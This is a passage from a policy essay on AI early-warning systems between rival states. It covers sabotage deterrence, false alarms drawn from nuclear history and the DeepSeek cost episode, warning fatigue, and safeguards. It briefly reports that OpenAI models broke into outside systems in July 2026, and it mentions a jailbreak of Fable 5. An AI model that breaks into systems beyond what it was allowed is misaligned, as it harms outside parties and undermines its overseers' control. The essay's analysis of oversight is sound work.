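Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that either country could carry out the threat. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats an objection he made in 2025 with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that neither side could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks would mostly cause delay, since a developer whose training run was corrupted could go back to an earlier saved copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing, though more slowly.

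Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a rival down. A developer that has to defend itself has fewer resources for research, and a state that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to hinder a rival's programme, but hindering it falls well short of the "assured" malfunction in the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

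Better defences could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

The attacks may also provoke a war. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of striking first. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity.

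Suppose each of two rival states watches five of the other's AI programmes with the alarm described earlier, which goes off in 5% of safe quarters. Together they would get about two false alarms a year. If leaders ordered sabotage after one in twenty of these, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within five years would be about 40%.

### Acting on a 27% alert

Suppose one of these states gets an alert with a 27% chance of being right. It can send a private diplomatic query, accuse its rival in public, or sabotage the project. Let *L* be the loss it would suffer from a real danger that nobody stops, here 100 units. Each response has a chance *e* of averting that loss and a cost *C* if the alert is false. Its value compared with doing nothing is

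$$V = p\,e\,L-(1-p)\,C$$

All the inputs below are invented. The query does a little harm because it reveals what the state can observe. The accusation damages relations and may expose a source. The harm from mistaken sabotage depends on how the victim reacts.

| Response | *e* with six months left | *e* with two weeks left | *C* | Value, six months | Value, two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic query | 30% | 2% | 0.5 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
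| Public accusation | 30% | 5% | 5 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
| Sabotage, if the rival absorbs a mistake | 40% | 40% | 10 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Sabotage, if a mistake leads to war | 40% | 40% | 100 | −62 | −62 |

With six months left, the query ranks first whatever the consequences of a mistaken attack, and it leaves time to try something else if it fails. With two weeks left, sabotage ranks first if the rival would tolerate an attack on a harmless project, and last if it wouldn't. So a short deadline justifies an attack only if the state also believes the rival would tolerate a mistake.

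Covert sabotage encourages that belief. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Mueller observes that threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain hidden. If a mistake would do as much harm as the danger itself, the state would need to be more than 71% sure the danger was real before sabotage was better than doing nothing.

A rival's answer to a query may not help much. A domestic developer that produced the right records could lower the chance of danger from 27% to 4%. A foreign government might refuse to share its records even if its project was harmless, because the records contain military and commercial secrets. If 80% of rivals with harmless projects and 95% of those with dangerous ones would refuse, a refusal raises the chance of danger only from 27% to 30%, so an official who treated it as proof of danger would be making a serious error.

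### Ways to ask, announce and inspect

An incident channel makes the query more likely to succeed when time is short. In the two-week case, the query becomes a better option than even the cheaper form of sabotage once its chance of success rises from 2% to about 15%. A state whose AI has caused an accident can also use the channel to explain it before anyone else interprets it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that states need such procedures before they deploy autonomous weapons, because it would be extremely hard to calm a crisis once one side had mistaken an accident for aggression.

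States could also give notice of large training runs. Rivals would then include the announced runs in their baselines, so the runs would not set off alarms. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, for much the same reason. Notice of a training run would not reveal better methods or a shift of chips into research, which are now two of the more likely causes of a surprise.

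Inspections could cover some of that. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors in laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. The main obstacle is the risk of exposing secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and run through the whole economy. An inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would reveal information that a rival could exploit.

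Their remedy is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would give military AI its own hardware, safety protocols or watermarks so that outsiders could recognise it. This might calm fears about weapons, but it would do less to calm fears about a sudden jump in a civilian research model's abilities, because those fears are about what the model could later be used to build.

Mazarr would go further and have both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives him some support. In its game models, the option of a preemptive strike made competition less stable, while shared dangers such as misaligned AI could make cooperation worthwhile. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and relies mainly on resilience, meaning networks, power grids and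 emergency services that can withstand an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. An advantage of resilience is that it still works after a missed warning.

### Treaties that wait for a sign

Two states that disagree about how dangerous AI is could agree to a treaty that takes effect only if a specified warning sign appears. For example, they might agree to cap training once evaluators chosen by both sides report that AI has doubled the pace of AI research. Neither state would have to slow down now, and a government that thinks the warning sign will never appear would give up little by agreeing.

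Choosing which sign should trigger an alert is the hard part. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines would work, and even supporters saw problems. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Between rivals, trustworthiness probably deserves more weight than subtlety, because each side could more easily dispute the result of a subtle test.

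A treaty condition can take effect without proof, as one did in the 1930s. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit battleships to 35,000 tons, with a clause that let them build larger ones if an outside power did. Two years later they asked Japan whether it was exceeding the limit. Japan refused to say, and they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. An AI treaty could similarly treat a failure to answer within a fixed time as meeting the condition, provided the states had already agreed what an adequate answer must contain. The naval clause was easier to apply, though, because it released its members from a limit instead of imposing one. A refusal also reveals little about what a state is building. Japan was secretly building the *Yamato*, a battleship that weighed over 60,000 tons.

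### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China put a few commitments in writing after President Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". It also announced a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council published nearly the same commitments a day later, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" and said the exchange would take place "in November 2026".

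The difference in wording may matter. President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use that name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A Chinese official could still read "SI incident" in the narrower sense that researchers give to superintelligence. The sentences that create the channel do not define an incident, name the offices at either end or set a deadline for replies. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) also reports a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

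Most of what is known about the November talks in Shenzhen comes from officials speaking afterwards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions a further understanding on guardrails, again without terms that anyone could check.

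EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in public Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. New US restrictions on AI chips were straining relations at the same time, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

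So far, only the September channel is of much use for early warning. It gives a worried government somewhere to send a query, and both sides have acknowledged it in writing. Neither has promised to announce training runs, admit inspectors or refrain from sabotage.

### How a watched state reacts

A state that knows its rival is watching could respond by being more open to show that it is harmless, by hiding its work, or by hurrying to finish before anyone can intervene. Nobody appears to have measured these reactions for AI, but arms control history has examples of the first two.

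In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and not to deliberately hide what the satellites were meant to observe. This openness gave away fairly little, since an analyst could count missile silos without learning how the missiles worked. The same year, they and other countries signed a biological weapons ban that had no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to violate it with a large secret programme. A vaccine laboratory looks much like a weapons laboratory, and in this respect AI is more like biology than like missile silos.

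Iraq is the clearest warning about sabotage. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear work in secret, and inspectors discovered the full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The raid may still have delayed Iraq's program, but outsiders could observe much less of it afterward. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) in the United States draws a harsher lesson from Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and from Soviet arms control. It expects China, as the side that is behind, to use any agreement to slow its rivals while it speeds up.

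It is harder to say whether monitoring makes states move faster. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that MAIM rewards whoever reaches superintelligence before the other side strikes, which would encourage states to race. *Against racing to AGI* predicts the opposite, because mutual sabotage slows both programmes. Both could be right at different stages. A state years from superintelligence gains little by racing, but one that expects to reach it within weeks may take the risk.

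These cases suggest that a watched state responds to what it expects the watcher to do, and to how much it must reveal to prove its innocence. MAIM gives the watched state reason to fear observation because it links observation directly to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja try to limit the damage by asking states not to harden their projects too much, but a data centre that Chinese intelligence can penetrate is probably open to other thieves too. The alternatives have a similar flaw. Mazarr's resilience, for example, includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would protect them from a strike but also keep the rival's warning system from detecting them.

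States can avoid part of this dilemma by choosing which facts to share. The start date and total compute of a planned training run would help a rival keep its baseline accurate, while the data centre's location would mostly help someone planning to attack it.

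## False alarms and how to limit their harm

A false alarm is an alert about a shift that did not happen, or that did not pose the danger people inferred from it. Governments that announce their training runs will alarm each other less often, but openness cannot prevent every mistake, and the remedy depends on what went wrong.

### Four kinds of mistake

The simplest kind of false alarm comes from a faulty measurement. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests automated fact-checking of research reports, includes a claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in "2,788M" hours of chip time. The true figure is 2.788 million, and a misread decimal point made it a thousand times too large. Training V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the wrong figure would have implied 3 × 10²⁷, thirty times the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. The automated checker caught the error by checking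 DeepSeek's own paper, but it wrongly added that the paper gives no dollar cost, and human reviewers approved its verdict anyway. Returning to the original source and repeating the measurement will expose most errors of this kind.

Repeating a measurement doesn't help when it is correct but its cause is harmless. In March 1980, US sensors correctly detected four missiles that Soviet submarines had launched to train their crews. One of the missiles seemed to be heading for North America. AI has no settled example yet, although the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss could become one if a backlog of human research turns out to explain it. In such cases, analysts need evidence about the cause, such as job logs and the dates when new methods first worked.

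In other cases the capability is real but people overrate its danger. The jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026 worked, but eight other models could produce the same demonstration without the jailbreak. Comparing a new capability with what attackers already have helps to avoid this mistake.

Finally, a false alarm may come from someone lying or boasting. Sherwood News reported that Elon Musk and Alexandr Wang accused DeepSeek of using banned chips, which would have made its low reported cost misleading. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with export rules. Nobody has publicly proved deception. Asking a suspect source to repeat its number achieves little, so analysts should look for records that are hard to fake and ask who gains from the alarm.

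### What investors read into $5.6 million

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, a one-day record (Insurance Journal, 2026). That evening, Kahn (2025) reported that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models had triggered the sell-off because they seemed to rival the best American models at a fraction of the training cost. Cheaper training could mean that developers would buy fewer Nvidia chips.

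DeepSeek had published the cost a month earlier, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), with a breakdown:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This is the price of renting 2,048 chips for about 57 days. The paper states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released on 20 January. Many people nevertheless compared it with American companies' total spending on AI. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion, which would be roughly 180 times the training cost.

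The omitted work can be large even within one stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly developed model, describes a search for the best learning rate, a setting that controls how strongly a model adjusts to each example. The team tried four rates, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. These runs took nearly 37,000 chip-hours, about seven times what DeepSeek listed for all of V3's later training, though the two teams may have used different chips.

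Amodei also argued that V3 cost roughly what an informed observer should have expected. He estimated that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so he expected a model three to four times cheaper than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, which he counted as another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would be unremarkable. He said only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $40 million, V3's expected cost would be $5 million.

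Amodei runs a competitor to DeepSeek, and both of his factors are guesses. Separately, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict that a model of V3's design would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. This makes DeepSeek's figure believable, but it doesn't show whether V3's abilities were surprising for that amount of compute.

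The episode did include real news. Amodei thought that V3's engineering was impressive and that the model nearly matched American models seven to ten months older. For the first time, a Chinese company had also led the industry in reducing costs. A good alert would have included those facts but not the conclusion that AI no longer needed many chips.

Some observers doubt that DeepSeek caused the crash. Understanding AI notes that investors reacted a week after R1 came out, and suspects that they had heard about President Trump's plan for tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which he announced later on the day of the crash, though the author admits he can't prove this. DeepSeek's app had become hugely popular over the preceding weekend, which could equally explain the timing. Shares in the power companies Vistra and Constellation also fell, and a fear of lower spending on data centres explains that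 better than a chip tariff does. DeepSeek is therefore the more likely cause, though the tariffs may have contributed.

Nvidia's shares recovered part of the loss the next day and were 58% higher a year later. By then, analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to invest roughly $475 billion in 2026. The later rise doesn't prove that selling was foolish at the time, but anyone could have corrected the comparison behind the panic by reading one sentence of the paper.

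### Missiles that were not there

Nuclear warning systems offer the best-documented false alarms, partly because a missile either arrives or doesn't. The table gives the main cases.

| Date | What the operators saw | Cause | What exposed the error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | 1,400 Soviet missiles | Test data entered the live system | Sensors reported no launches | 8 minutes |
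| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | A faulty chip | No sensor reports; random numbers that differed between command posts | Minutes to doubt it, 33 to end the bomber alert |
| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 missiles | The same chip | No sensor reports | 17 minutes to end the bomber alert |
| 26 September 1983 | 5 American missiles | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Too few missiles for a first strike; nothing on radar | About 5 minutes to report it as false, 23 to be sure |
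| 25 January 1995 | 1 missile rising off Norway | A research rocket | Its path led away from Russia | About 8 minutes |

The times for 1979 come from NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. It also describes how an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report an all-out attack. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone President Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Kimball (2019) dates that call to June 1980 instead.

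The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives a timeline of the first June incident. Within two minutes of the first false display, the Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines. After 12 minutes, displays at the Pentagon's command centre also showed 200 missiles. NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, never showed any. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip had been randomly replacing zeros with twos.

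In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, and that officials blamed a chip for organisational failures.

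In 1983, the safeguard was one Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, who decided that the new satellite system's warning was wrong. The KGB, by contrast, had strong reason to pass on even weak evidence of an attack. In a secret speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), its chairman, Yuri Andropov, had made it the agency's main objective from 1981 "not to miss" preparations for one. Norway announced its 1995 rocket launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crew. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was already active when officers worked out where the rocket was going. Similarly, announcing an AI training run will calm a rival only if the announcement reaches the analysts who watch for such runs.

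### Iraq, where the check came too late

Operators could settle each missile alarm in minutes because they had a second kind of sensor and knew what an attack should look like. American analysts had neither advantage with Iraq. In October 2002, US intelligence judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. In autumn 2004, the inspectors they sent to find the weapons reported that Iraq had no stockpiles and had not restarted the nuclear programme.

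Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons rested on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile weapons laboratories to German intelligence and later admitted inventing them. American officials had not questioned him themselves before the war. The evidence for a nuclear programme included aluminium tubes that most analysts took for centrifuge parts. Specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were better suited to rockets.

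This error was more likely because analysts had underestimated Iraq's secret nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War and didn't want to do so again. Saddam Hussein also kept his intentions ambiguous, partly to deter Iran. When UN inspectors returned and found no weapons in more than 700 inspections, many officials took this as proof that Iraq was hiding them well, so finding nothing could not clear Iraq.

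A disputed AI alert is more like the prewar intelligence on Iraq's weapons than a missile alarm, because no event settles within half an hour whether a model is dangerous. Nobody has yet settled whether Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in August 2026. Before they investigate an alert, analysts should write down what result would make them withdraw it.

### Do people stop listening?

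About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Researchers therefore have plenty of data on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings, but their results conflict.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) reports the largest effect. It compares tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal. Deaths and injuries are the outcomes that matter, but they don't show whether people ignored the warnings.

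Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked residents what they had done soon after a real warning. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves. If the coefficients give the effect of one percentage point, a ratio ten points higher cuts the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%. But the raw link was weak, and the ratio alone accounted for only about 4% of the variation in sheltering.

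The respondents also did not know how often their warnings were false. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale, although most areas had false-alarm ratios above 50%. If people don't notice false alarms, it is hard to see how the alarms could discourage them. People may respond to their experience without being able to report it, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some way that the study did not measure.

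Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States and found no cry-wolf effect. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the average county ratio was already about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. Because the ratio had so little room to rise, the survey could easily have missed an effect that exists at lower ratios.

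The evidence suggests that false alarms moderately reduce people's response to warnings in some settings, but not that people stop listening after a few mistakes. Lim and colleagues cite work by Ripberger and others which found that undetected tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service.

Nobody appears to have measured warning fatigue among the people who would receive AI alerts. It could be stronger among them than among households, because sheltering from a tornado takes a family half an hour, whereas each delayed release can cost a company millions of dollars. Trained staff may also become faster at dismissing alerts. The second June alert in 1980 lasted half as long as the first. The shorter response helped because the alert was false, but Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same staff could have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of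 faulty data.

### The costs of an alarm and of silence

A false alarm about AI can harm the people it is meant to protect. For two weeks in June 2026, the withdrawal of Mythos 5 left organisations without a tool they had been using to defend their software. The loss of trust is harder to measure, but a developer that remembers the episode will probably want evidence before it obeys the next warning.

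The same alert harms small developers more than large ones. If three engineers spend 11 days answering the analysts' questions, a company of 30 people loses a tenth of its staff for that time, while a company of 3,000 is barely affected. Investors can also lose money before anyone has checked the claim, as happened in January 2025.

Governments may also use an alarm to justify something they already wanted. People soon used DeepSeek's release to argue for opposite policies on chip exports. Amodei thought it made strict controls even more important, while Understanding AI argued that it cast doubt on their purpose. A false alarm could give officials a pretext to seize control of a company's models. The worst outcome between rival states is escalation, since a government prepared to sabotage a dangerous project might attack a harmless one.

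The harm from a false alarm is visible, and people remember who raised the alarm. A missed warning can be far worse, but nobody can identify its victims in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into outside systems before anyone raised an alert, and the damage was limited only because of what the models happened to do.

A quiet alarm can also reassure people more than it should. Take the hypothetical alarm with a 2% base rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If it catches 90% of dangerous shifts, a quarter without an alert lowers the chance of danger to

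$$\frac{0.02\times0.10}{0.02\times0.10+0.98\times0.95}\approx0.2\%$$

If it catches only 45%, the chance falls to 1.2%. The coordinator hears nothing in either case and doesn't know the detection rate. A quarterly notice should therefore list the programmes nobody could test, instead of announcing that all is well.

### Safeguards and their prices

The first safeguard against false alarms in missile warning was the use of independent sources. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars track the missile itself, so a single fault is unlikely to mislead both. After June 1980, the Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's message, in most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Sources must have separate origins to be independent, so ten reports that repeat one defector's claims count as one source. Requiring sources to agree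 takes time and misses some real dangers that only one source detects.

Graded alerts let staff investigate many odd signals without frightening everyone. From January 1979 to June 1980, the US system held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers, and none reached the final level, which would have included the president. This filtering takes a lot of staff time. Raising the alert level can also trigger actions that nobody intended. On 3 June 1980, the duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the confusion, but under standing procedures it prompted the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post.

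Starting a bomber's engines is a good first step because crews can shut them down again. Similarly, an AI developer could suspend copying rights or delay a launch by a few days while evaluators repeat a test. Even these steps have drawbacks, and a rival may misread them. After the 1979 alert, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and respond in kind, and an official could not rule it out.

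An automatic expiry date keeps a mistaken measure from lasting longer than the evidence for it. The order against Fable 5 had no expiry date. But an expiry date also gives a developer a reason to withhold records until the measure expires, and a real danger may last longer than the measure. One solution is to let the measure expire automatically only if the developer has supplied the records analysts requested.

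Operators can learn from a false alarm by reviewing it. After the 1979 alert, NORAD set up a board modelled on aircraft accident investigations. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault. NORAD still built a separate centre for testing software, so that test data could not enter the live system again. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, made the causes and repairs public in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). In 1985, GAO put the cost of fixing a 46-cent chip and the test problems at over $16 million.

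Defense Secretary Harold Brown wanted to be "brutally honest internally" but to avoid publicity. Secrecy hides weaknesses from an enemy, but it also lets an organisation avoid awkward questions. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of its computer errors, which staff thought occurred two or three times a year. Hart and Goldwater wrote a classified and a public version of their report, and an AI coordinator could do the same. Publication would also help with warning fatigue. Trainor and colleagues found that many people distinguish between a reasonable warning that turned out wrong and one that nobody should have issued. People need an explanation to tell which kind they received.

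Staff who warn in good faith need protection, or they will wait until they are certain before speaking up. People who call an alarm false need protection too. When Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a Soviet missile alert to be false in 1983, his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook during the incident. Protecting people who warn in good faith means some careless or self-interested warnings will go unpunished. The law could limit this by requiring people to state what they saw, how they know it and how sure they are, and by withholding protection from anyone who knowingly lies.

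### How many false alarms are worth one catastrophe?

Some people think almost any number of false alarms is justified, because a hundred unnecessary delays would do far less harm than missing one danger that could kill millions. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney reasoned this way after the attacks of September 2001, arguing that the government should respond to a 1% chance of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty.

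Others answer that an alarm protects people only if they act on it. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one "to be ignored". Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter warning times affected casualties about equally, and concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes. The National Weather Service has since cut false alarms, but as a result it misses more tornadoes and gives shorter notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that Simmons sees merit in that choice.

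The dispute depends on how quickly people stop responding. Suppose a strict alarm catches 60% of dangers and recipients act on 80% of its alerts, so it leads to action in 48% of dangerous cases. A more sensitive alarm that catches 90% does better as long as recipients act on more than 53% of its alerts. If their response fell as steeply as sheltering did in Trainor and colleagues' study, the sensitive alarm would keep its advantage until the false-alarm ratio had risen by about 26 percentage points. That figure could be far off, because households are a poor model for AI companies, but the example shows that a sensitive alarm can still lead to action more often despite some fatigue.

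High stakes are also a weaker reason to act on a warning when the response could itself be catastrophic. A nuclear launch on a false warning would have caused the disaster the system was meant to prevent, and the war in Iraq killed well over 100,000 people. A short release delay carries no comparable risk. The case for tolerating many false alarms is therefore convincing for cheap, reversible measures and weak for preventive war or sabotage. It is hardest to judge for an expensive pause when there is too little time to check the warning, because waiting and acting could both be very serious mistakes.

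A coordinator can check whether its alerts are losing their effect by recording how long each recipient takes to respond and what they do. If responses slow after false alarms at the lowest grade, the coordinator can send lowest-grade alerts to fewer people without making the alarm less sensitive.
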